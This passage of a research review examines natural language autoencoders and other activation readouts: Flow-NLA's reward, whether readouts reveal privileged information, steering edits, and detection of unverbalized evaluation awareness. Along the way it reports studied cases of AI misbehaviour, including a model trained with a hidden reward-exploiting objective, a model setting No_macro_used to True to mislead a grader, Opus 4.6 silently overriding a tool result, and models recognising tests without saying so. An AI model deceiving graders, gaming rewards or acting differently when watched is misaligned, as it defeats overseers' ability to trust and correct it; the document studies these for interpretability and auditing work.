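In the splice test, the same model's restorations of half-noised activations raised the larger Llama's loss by only 0.05. Each half-noised copy carries at most 2,048 bits about the original activation. Every coordinate has variance 1 before the mixing, and at *t* = 0.5 the signal and the noise are equally strong, so each of the 4,096 coordinates can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits about its original value. The network fills in the rest from what it has learned about activations in general.

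The noisy copy preserves the least information about directions along which activations vary little. If the variance along one of them is 0.1, the copy carries at most ½ log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.07 bits about the activation's position along it. If a yes/no fact depends on that direction and the rest of the activation carries no information about the fact, the restored activation will contain a definite answer that is little better than a guess. Restoring the same activation several times with fresh noise and applying a probe to each copy would reveal the loss even where the splice test misses it, because the answer would vary between copies.

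### States compatible with a description

An ordinary NLA's reconstructor returns one vector for each description. Suppose all activations have length 1, and let *μ* be the average of those compatible with a description. If the reconstructor returns a vector *u* of length 1, its expected squared error is 2 − 2 *u* · *μ*. The best it can do is to point *u* in the direction of *μ*, which gives

lowest possible error = 2 − 2‖*μ*‖.

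The lowest possible error depends only on the length of the average of the activations compatible with the description. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations in a plane, pointing right, left, up and down. Their average is zero, so without a description the lowest possible error is 2. A description that rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but right and left still cancel, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer is not rewarded.

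Other descriptions of the same four activations show how uneven the reward is.

| Directions left open | Information in the description | Length of the average | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 bits | 0 | 2 |
| Right, left | 1 bit | 0 | 2 |
| Right, up | 1 bit | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Right, up, down | 0.42 bits | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Right | 2 bits | 1 | 0 |

A description that rules out only "left" earns a reward, while one that rules out both "up" and "down" does not, even though the second provides more than twice as much information.

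Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' method, gives the reconstructor a description of the activation and a noisy copy of it, and the reconstructor's task is to remove the noise. Suppose the activation can be right, up, left or down, and the true one is right, (1, 0). The noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5), with noise of standard deviation 0.6 in each coordinate. Without a description, the probability is 51% for right and 44% for up, and left and down share the rest. The best estimate is the weighted average, (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. A description that rules out up and down raises the probability of right to 95.5%, which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the squared error to 0.008. The reconstructor needs both inputs to identify right, because the noisy copy makes left unlikely and the description rules out up.

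The amount of noise matters. With almost none, the copy reveals the activation and the description adds nothing. With nothing but noise, the reconstructor can only return the average again, and the blind spot is back. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

reward = −½ ∫ (average of ‖*ε* − *ε̂*‖²) d*λ*, with *λ* from −8 to 8,

where *ε̂* is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise *ε*, and *λ* is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. Apart from a term that is the same for every description, this is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor gives to the real activation. In the example, ruling out the vertical pair raises the reward by about ln 2 = 0.69, which is exactly the one bit of information that the description provides.

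The reconstructor can now also generate activations that fit a description, although Lek and colleagues use these samples only to check its training. The first version of their reward compared such samples with the real activation. Under that reward, the samples became too similar to each other as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose from 32% to 50%. Outside the 64 strongest directions, their variance fell from 96% to 78% of what it should have been, so their spread would have underestimated how much the description leaves open. With the final reward, which needs no samples, this variance settled at 100% of the correct value.

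### Fewer false claims but no more information

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three models and used a judge model to compare the descriptions. The table lists the ordinary NLA's figure first and Flow-NLA's second.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims unsupported or contradicted | 84% → 72% | 78% → 61% | 81% → 73% |
| Writing defects per description | 1.63 → 0.99 | 1.38 → 0.89 | 1.50 → 0.75 |
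| Questions about the source text | 79.7% → 80.3% | 84.2% → 83.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% |
| Choosing the real continuation | 97.6% → 96.6% | 96.2% → 96.2% | 96.0% → 95.4% |
| Predicting the model's response | 74.9 → 72.9 | 82.4 → 84.8 | 73.6 → 69.6 |

False claims and writing defects fell for all three models, but most of the checked claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Writing also still got worse during training, though more slowly. The judge did not assess predictions of later text or claims about hidden computation, so the results don't show whether those became more reliable.

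The scores in the last three rows, which measure how much a reader can learn from a description, hardly changed. The response scores went down for two models and up for one, in a test with only 248 conversations. In a stricter test, the judge answered questions whose answers differ between two very similar texts, and its performance with the right description was compared with its performance with the other text's description. Flow-NLA did slightly worse than the ordinary method for Qwen and Gemma, and about the same for Apertus.

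The descriptions improved in accuracy and style, although the four-direction example suggests they should have become more informative, because the new reward counts information that the old one ignores. Real descriptions may rarely leave open possibilities that cancel out as neatly as right and left, in which case the blind spot would matter little in practice. The drop in false claims would then need another explanation. Flow-NLA also scores descriptions with a slowly updated average of the reconstructor's weights, while the ordinary recipe uses the current weights, and this could have made training steadier. Lek and colleagues caution against attributing the whole difference to the new objective. Training an ordinary NLA with the same averaged scoring would show how much of the difference remains.

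## Whether a readout says more than the input text does

Auditors usually have the transcript of the conversation they are investigating. A readout helps them only if it reveals something about the target model that they could not learn from the transcript, and few of the tests described so far check for this. A reader can reconstruct much of the prompt from an activation. If the reader is a language model, it can then answer most questions as if it had read the text.

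In the Dallas example, a reader that names Texas may have got the answer from its own training rather than from the model's internal states. Researchers call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

### Answering without the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares answers with and without activations on a benchmark from earlier work on activation readers. Each question asks for a fact about something the prompt names, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the constellation that contains a star. A reader trained on the LatentQA data received the activations of every token, while the same language model read the prompt and question as ordinary text.

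With Llama-3.1-8B, the text alone and the activations both averaged 0.64. With Ministral-8B, the text alone averaged 0.68 and the activations 0.61. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 and 0.27, even though it got one attempt for each layer of the reader and needed only one to be correct. The trained reader did better than the text alone in some categories, such as athletes' sports, where it scored 0.84 on Llama against 0.76. But an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which favours a reader trained to be brief.

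To test whether activations contain enough of the prompt to explain such scores, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text and also averaged 0.64. Reconstructions from a single activation were worse, and the average with them was about 0.3. Patchscopes scored about 0.1 when limited to one layer of the target model and one of the reader.

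This evidence shows that trained readers could work by reconstructing the prompt, but it doesn't prove that they do. It also shows that this benchmark can't distinguish a reader that reconstructs the prompt from one that reports the target model's own processing.

### What the reader already knows

To give the target model facts that the reader lacked, the same researchers then fine-tuned it on biographies of invented people, each with a nationality and a favourite food, drink, sport, game and kind of music. When these attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with each name, the LatentQA reader named the right country 72% of the time. The figure fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on them. The reader's answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than those the new target had learned, so they were mostly guesses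 based on the names.

In the hardest version, the names and the answers were invented words. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Which model had learned the invented facts | LatentQA reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 0 |
| Target and reader | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Reader only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Accuracy depended on what the reader had learned, and the target's knowledge made no visible difference. The comparison is imperfect because the zeros come from a version with more possible answers, and a reader that has never seen an invented word would struggle to name it even if the activation encodes it. The other rows had at most ten possible answers per attribute, so guessing accounts for part of those scores. A linear probe trained on the target's activations scored 18 to 38%, no better than the readers, which suggests that the facts weren't easy to extract.

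Better training may help, since the activation oracles described earlier recovered some facts about invented people that they had not learned themselves. A reader can therefore sometimes report facts that only the target has learned, but a test shows this only if the reader could not have answered without the target's activations.

Using a reader from another model family would not fully avoid the problem, since an unrelated model would still know that Dallas is in Texas. Such a reader may also struggle to read the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six categories of the original benchmark, where a Llama reader scored between 0.41 and 0.84. Ministral could answer most of those questions from the text, so its low scores evidently came from failing to read the activations.

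### Questions the transcript does not settle

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï states the general condition for an advantage. Let *π* be one run of the target model, including its weights, its input and its computation, and let *A*(*π*) be the set of statements true of that run. A monitor sees only some part of the run, *X*(*π*), which might be the transcript, an activation or both. Its observation *x* settles the statements that are true of every run that would have looked the same:

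*A*_X(*x*) = ⋂ { *A*(*π*′) : *X*(*π*′) = *x* }.

Giving a monitor the activations as well as the transcript can improve its accuracy only on statements that the transcript does not settle. A monitor that reads the activations alone can do worse than one that reads the transcript, because an activation may not encode every detail of the text in a usable form.

The runs being compared may come from models with different weights. This matters because, for a known set of weights, the transcript determines every activation, and anyone could rerun the model to obtain them. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target can do nearly the same thing. It can infer the prompt from the activation, repeat the target's inference with similar weights, and report the result. A convincing test needs a question that can't be answered from the transcript or from knowledge the verbalizer inherited from the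 target.

Many published results don't meet this standard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizer's descriptions more often mention being tested when the transcript is an evaluation than when it is a real conversation, and do so less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to look realistic. This pattern would appear if Claude privately suspects a test, but also if the verbalizer merely summarised the prompt, because the less realistic prompts look more like tests. A useful control would be to have a separate model rate how test-like the transcripts look, then check whether the descriptions still differ among transcripts with equal ratings.

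There is some evidence that released NLAs mostly summarise the input text. Denamganaï cites work by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, although the switch lost the equivalent of roughly 20 to 60% of the gains from reinforcement learning. Information that survives such a transfer is more likely to be about the text, which both models can read, than about either model's internal workings.

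### Era, age and native language

Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that Qwen3-8B represents but cannot report when asked. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a piece of prose was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. All three help predict the next word, but chatbot training probably doesn't teach a model to state them. The researchers removed documents that revealed the answer, leaving 901 blog posts, 996 prose excerpts and 849 essays.

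Qwen then answered 32 wordings of the question, each once from the document and once from an NLA's descriptions of activations at random positions in the document. It was more accurate with the descriptions under almost every wording. The verbalizer also started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, so these answers contain something that Qwen doesn't produce when it reads the text alone.

Claude Opus 4.8 was considerably more accurate than either when it read the documents itself. A strong reader can therefore answer these questions fairly well from the text, and an auditor with access to Opus would have done better to ignore the activations. The descriptions gave a weak reader more usable information by making a fact easier to extract, but they added nothing to what the document contains. Bazzani and Mossing accept that the test works only for models near Qwen3-8B's level, and recommend choosing new attributes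 for stronger ones.

It is less certain that the advantage came from Qwen's own states. The verbalizer's warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, for five positions in each of 100,000 documents. It may have learned from these to comment on a text's period or its author's background, which nothing led Qwen to do. The descriptions also gave Qwen many attempts at each document, with eight samples at each of four to eight positions. One could separate these explanations by fine-tuning Qwen on the same summaries, with the text as its input, and sampling the same number of answers.

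### Whether a hint changed the answer

The same paper includes a question about the model's behaviour instead of its input. Qwen sees 31 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The mark is on the correct option in the first 30 and on a wrong one in the last. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the mark and ask again. A correct answer this time means the mark had misled Qwen, while the same wrong answer means it made no difference. The researchers kept only questions on which Qwen was consistent in at least four of five attempts, which left 438 of each kind, matched for difficulty.

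Opus 4.8 then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last mark, along with 48 other descriptions labelled with the correct verdict, and estimated the probability that the hint had misled Qwen. The answer in the transcript is wrong whether or not the hint misled Qwen. Matching for difficulty keeps the judge from relying on which questions are hard, but other clues remain, because some wrong options are tempting without any mark. Bazzani and Mossing report no score for a judge that sees only the questions, so the size of any gain from the activations is unknown.

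Scores on this test levelled off early in training, and none of the changes to the method raised them much. A larger study, which did include a text-only baseline, is part of the basis for suggesting that activations hold little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

### Predicting what an edit would change

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested readouts on ordinary behaviour that nobody had planted. Its system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses from a target model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour and investigates it by editing the prompt and sampling again. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 responses.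 When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

Each investigation yields claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 percentage points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought each edit worth trying. Removing vague or confounded cases left 1,294 claims about Gemma. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either unaided or with up to five queries to one kind of readout. In the table, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a score of 1 means the predictor ranked every true claim above every false one.

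| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No readout helped any predictor, and two readouts made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, with other numbers of queries and token positions, and after an overnight search for better prompts. The predictors had room to improve, because the claims depend on how a particular model would respond to another prompt, which the transcript alone doesn't settle. It is unclear how much room they had, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

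The readouts changed some of the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its prediction on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "no effect". This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. In one example, Gemma had to call a tool for a streaming site and filled in the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the default value from a different tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. With the transcript alone, it had leaned towards the correct answer.

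Karvonen and colleagues also found that the NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Looser supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by 0.001, so nearly all their predictive value was already in the transcript.

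A defender of NLAs could reply that auditors use them to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. To test whether an NLA is needed for that, the researchers described the behaviour in four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, including Claude's unexpected switch to Russian, without the cause. They asked two older Claude models, trained before those results appeared, to guess the cause. The NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every combination of model and behaviour. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which could have influenced their wording. Still, the NLA wasn't necessary for thinking of these hypotheses.

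Another experiment in the study is relevant to readers that start as copies of the target. If a model has special access to its own workings, it should learn to predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. The model predicting itself did no better in either case. An earlier study of the same two models had found an advantage for self-prediction on the narrower task of predicting the effect of hints, so the question remains open. These models read transcripts, not inserted activations, but the result suggests that sharing the target's weights gives less of an advantage than one might fear, at least for predicting behaviour.

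### Secrets planted in the model

CHIVE's result was negative, but the same kinds of readout succeed on models with planted secrets. In the Taboo game, the prompts carry no information about the secret word, and a reader that starts from the original model has not learned it either. Bazzani and Mossing also rule out hints in the model's own replies, because their NLA reads the token that opens the reply, before the model has written anything. Apart from lucky guesses at common words, the reader can therefore name the secret word only by using information from the activation.

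Injecting concepts rules out the same alternatives without fine-tuning. The researchers add a vector for one of 58 concepts to the target's layer-12 activations while it processes an unrelated document, then check whether the NLA mentions the concept. The injection doesn't change the document, so someone reading only the text could guess the concept no better than chance. But the added vector is as long as a typical activation at that layer, and success with such a strong signal doesn't show that a verbalizer would detect a faint one that arose naturally.

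A third design subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's at the same token *p* of the same input *x*:

Δ*h* = *h*ₚ(*x*; fine-tuned) − *h*ₚ(*x*; original).

This removes whatever the two models compute in the same way from the prompt, so a summary of the prompt no longer helps. It assumes that a verbalizer trained on whole activations can interpret a difference between activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this assumption with analogies of the form king − man + woman, using four released NLAs. With activations taken at the words themselves, the verbalizers named the expected answer in 80 to 87% of descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. They could have solved some of the analogies from the other two words. Among descriptions that mentioned neither of those words, though, the answer appeared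 even more often, in 91 to 95%.

The method recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models, and further training on differences improved the results for models held out of that training. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, where activations can't depend on what the user writes later, so the difference there comes entirely from fine-tuning. On models trained to give harmful advice, the NLAs did better than a baseline without access to activations but worse than the best specialised methods for comparing models.

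The secret is readable before the conversation starts, which also suggests why these tests are easier than CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning leaves content in the activations that doesn't belong there. An auditor can often find the secret by looking for concepts that appear in the readout but not in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in the readout, and the auditor needs to find the connection between that feature of the prompt and the behaviour.

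The auditing game is closer to a real investigation. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the reward models that grade its answers. They then had investigators who did not know the objective look for it. Interpretability tools helped, but searching the training data was a strong alternative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same task to automated agents. Agents with an NLA found the root cause more effectively than the baselines did. They could succeed without access to the data that had produced the misbehaviour, and the NLA had not been trained on that data either.

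Those successes can't have come from searching the data, but they may not have come from reading states either. If the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, as the usual recipe implies, it would inherit the hidden objective, and its own weights could lead it to mention reward models whatever activation it received. This would still help an auditor, who only needs to find the objective. To test whether the activations were responsible, one could start the verbalizer from a version of the model without the objective, or feed activations from such a version to a verbalizer copied from the misaligned model and see whether it still mentions reward models.

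An auditor can also question the target model directly, so a readout should be compared with what questioning reveals as well as with the transcript. In Denamganaï's summary of this literature, agents with well-designed prompting tools did better than agents with activation readers, including oracles, on a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours. With models trained to keep secrets, writing the first words of their reply extracted more than reading their internal states. Such planted information is absent from the transcript, but it isn't privileged in the strict sense if the right prompt can bring it out.

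## Whether the model uses what the readout reports

A readout can correctly report content that has no effect on what the model does next. In the Dallas sentence, "Texas" is readable at the last token, but the model works out the capital from an earlier one. A model uses some content if its output would differ were that content different, so researchers test for use by changing the state and watching the output. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering from their comparison of readouts because it is so informative. A predictor that can intervene on the model could nearly run the experiment it is supposed to predict.

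### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses properties such as part of speech by deleting them from its final vectors and checking whether it could still predict words.

They first train a linear classifier to predict the property. If *W* is its matrix of weights, they multiply every vector by a projection matrix *P* with

*W P* = 0,

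which deletes the directions the classifier relies on. Another classifier might still find the property elsewhere in the vector, so they repeat the procedure until a new one does no more than one percentage point better than always giving the most common label.

Deleting any direction can make the model's predictions worse, so the experiment also deletes the same number of random directions for comparison. With nothing deleted, BERT predicts 94% of the words correctly, which is high because the word it has to predict is in its input.

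| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
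| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly uses part of speech, since deleting it does far more harm than deleting random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker. BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, and deleting up to 738 directions leaves so little that deleting random ones does almost as much damage. In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to over 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. Deleting grammatical relations had therefore removed other information too.

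BERT does not appear to use phrase boundaries to predict words. The probe finds them easily, yet BERT predicts words slightly better when they are removed from its internal states. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not indicate which ones mattered for prediction.

But a property that a model doesn't use in one layer or setting may matter in another. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. BERT also learned its task by predicting hidden words, and when they hid the word, deleting information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. The method deletes only what a linear classifier can find, so a model could still use information about the property that is encoded nonlinearly.

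### Rewriting "rabbit" as "mouse"

Replacing a property's value allows a more specific prediction than deleting the property, because the output should change to match the new value rather than just get worse. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) lets researchers make the replacement in English.

Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet about the carrot with "rabbit", the rhyme that its verbalizer names at the line break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote this description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor, AR, turned both versions into vectors, which differ by

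Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description).

The researchers scaled Δ to length 1 and steered the model with it at the line break. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the errors they share, and anything in the activation that the description misses stays in place.

At a steering strength *α* of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the reported success rate was only about half. Some lines were garbled, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

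Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited description, rescaled to the original length, did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". That test used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the model's rhyme planning.

The choice of layer may explain the difference. Replacing a vector at one layer doesn't change the vectors at earlier layers, which later tokens can still use through attention. If Opus 4.6's plan is stored in those earlier vectors, or spread over several tokens, the replacement misses it. The model might also work out the rhyme again when it reaches the end of the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

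Steering can also push much harder than a replacement. The researchers scale Δ to length 1, so the size of the push depends on *α*, not on how far the edit moved the reconstruction. In Denamganaï's tests on a smaller model, changing one token turned the reconstruction by about 1.6°, a shift of roughly 3% of its length. At *α* = 0.5, steering would make that shift about 18 times as large. The couplet edit changed many words, so it probably needed less amplification, but steering may still work where the unamplified shift does nothing.

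### Rewriting "rewarded" as "penalized"

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment, on models that consider how they will be graded without mentioning it, avoids this problem. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had instructions not to use macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader.

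Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler case in Opus 4.6. A user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even numbers. Without the code, the model always gives an odd number. With it, the model almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward.

The researchers chose the token that closes the line of code, where the model strongly encodes the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of that activation, averaged the resulting differences and added the average at that token only. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. Every answer was still a number.

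This is a stronger test because the edit introduces neither a number nor the word "odd". The added vector therefore can't have worked by promoting the words of the answer, and must have affected something the model uses to choose between odd and even.

The behaviour itself is fragile, though. The size of the reward strongly affects how often the model gives even numbers, and tiny numerical differences in how the model runs also have an effect. The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

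They see the result as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. In that case the state still influences the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief.

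### Edits with opposite meanings

A random vector is a weak control because models seem less sensitive to random changes than to differences between real activations. An edit with a different meaning is better. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used two opposing edits on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that often interrupts its maths solutions with "Wait" and checks its work.

The NLA's descriptions of activations at paragraph breaks contained "Wait" 43.6% of the time when the next paragraph began with that word, and 1.7% of the time when it showed no sign of doubt. Vitenko then replaced the end of each description, which predicts the coming text, with a fixed passage predicting either doubt or another step of the solution. Vitenko added the difference once, with *α* = 0.25, and counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

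| Kind of break | No vector added | Doubt edit | Continue edit | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.8% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Just before "Wait" | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 94.1% |

Each edit had an effect that matched its meaning, and neither the other edit nor the random vector produced that effect. However, each passage quotes a possible next sentence, one starting with "Wait" and the other with "Therefore", so the vectors may only have made those words more likely, as "mouse" may have done in the couplet. At higher strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the effect no longer depended on what the edit meant.

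Vitenko also averaged the continue edit over 35 breaks in one solution and added the result throughout other solutions. This shortened the answers to 997 easy school problems by 43%, while random vectors of the same strength did not shorten them. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on those problems and by 7 points on competition problems. It may have fallen because some of the suppressed checks were useful, but the experiment can't separate this from other side effects of steering.

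### A tool result the model ignored

Researchers can also compare a description with the results of another method that traces causes. During the audit of Opus 4.6, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

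The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and then used that answer instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder entry contributed to an output. An entry for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem. Both this entry and one for the tool's 92 contributed to the model's answer, but the first contributed more.

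The graph supports the claim about where the answer came from, but it is an estimate. Šekrst and Geld treat such a graph as a hypothesis until someone changes the internal state and sees the predicted result, as researchers did when they swapped Texas for California.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, which the graph does not cover. These mentions appeared only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. Their conclusion depends on the absence of earlier mentions, which is weak evidence because a verbalizer can omit things the activation contains.

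### A belief nobody can observe

Evaluation awareness is harder to check than a rhyme or a sum, because nobody can observe whether a model takes a conversation for a test, and the model may not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

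In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to retire it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. One NLA description nevertheless referred to the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. Merely describing a question as exam-like was not supposed to count. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the grading model's on 97%. The team then changed the conditions in three ways that should alter the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

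The researchers first compared evaluations with ordinary use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

Two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation isn't clearly above the floor. The measure also magnifies small grading errors. If the grading model wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

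Next, the researchers steered the model with the difference between its activations for a prompt that announces a test and those for a matched prompt that doesn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this vector raised measured awareness and subtracting the vector lowered it, even for exam questions where the model never mentioned a test. The increase is unsurprising, because steering put the idea of a test into the activations that the verbalizer then read. The decrease is more informative because it suggests that the unsteered activations already contained something along this direction.

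Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a casual message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several differences were within the noise.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. A sample of fifty random tokens will rarely include the few words that mention the test, but even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

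Asking the model directly takes fewer resources, but the question may lead it to conclusions it had not reached while answering, and a deceptive model could lie. The researchers speculate that a verbalizer is less prone to both problems, because it sees only one activation and its training rewards a full description.

Šekrst and Geld object that these experiments don't show what the state represents. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it has the format of a benchmark, would respond to all three changes in the same way. Some of the excerpts that counted as aware fit this reading. One described its prompt's genre as "2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context", which a model could recognise without representing whether it is being tested now.

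### A label for unspoken awareness

To separate belief from format, researchers need to know whether the model took each prompt for a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* creates this label by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about tests and about the sign from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

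They then varied the system prompt. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the prompt identified the model as a member of this family, with or without a statement about whether the conversation was an evaluation.

| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
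| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The exam questions have the same format in every column, so the sign doesn't depend on format alone. But when the system prompt made no statement, the sign did vary with format. It appeared mostly on exam-style questions, where the original Qwen often writes that it is answering a test question, and rarely on requests that the original Qwen identifies as possible safety tests. It hardly ever appeared in tool-use tasks, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation.

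The researchers used the sign to test ten linear probes, 22 ways of reading the J-lens, and activation oracles, all built on the original Qwen. Each method had to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. The median score over four benchmarks was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best J-lens reading, and 0.63 for the best oracle question, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

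Even these figures overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers used the same scores to choose the best variants. On one benchmark, a method could score well without detecting awareness, since the first word of the prompt predicted the sign with a score of 0.97. On another, all three methods scored close to chance.

The study did not include NLAs, so it neither confirms nor refutes the findings on Opus 4.6. But it makes a better test possible, in which researchers run an NLA on prompts from a single benchmark and check whether its descriptions mention evaluation more often when the sign later appears. Using a single benchmark would rule out format differences between benchmarks as the explanation for a positive result. The sign would still be a trained behaviour used as a proxy for belief.

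### What a successful intervention proves

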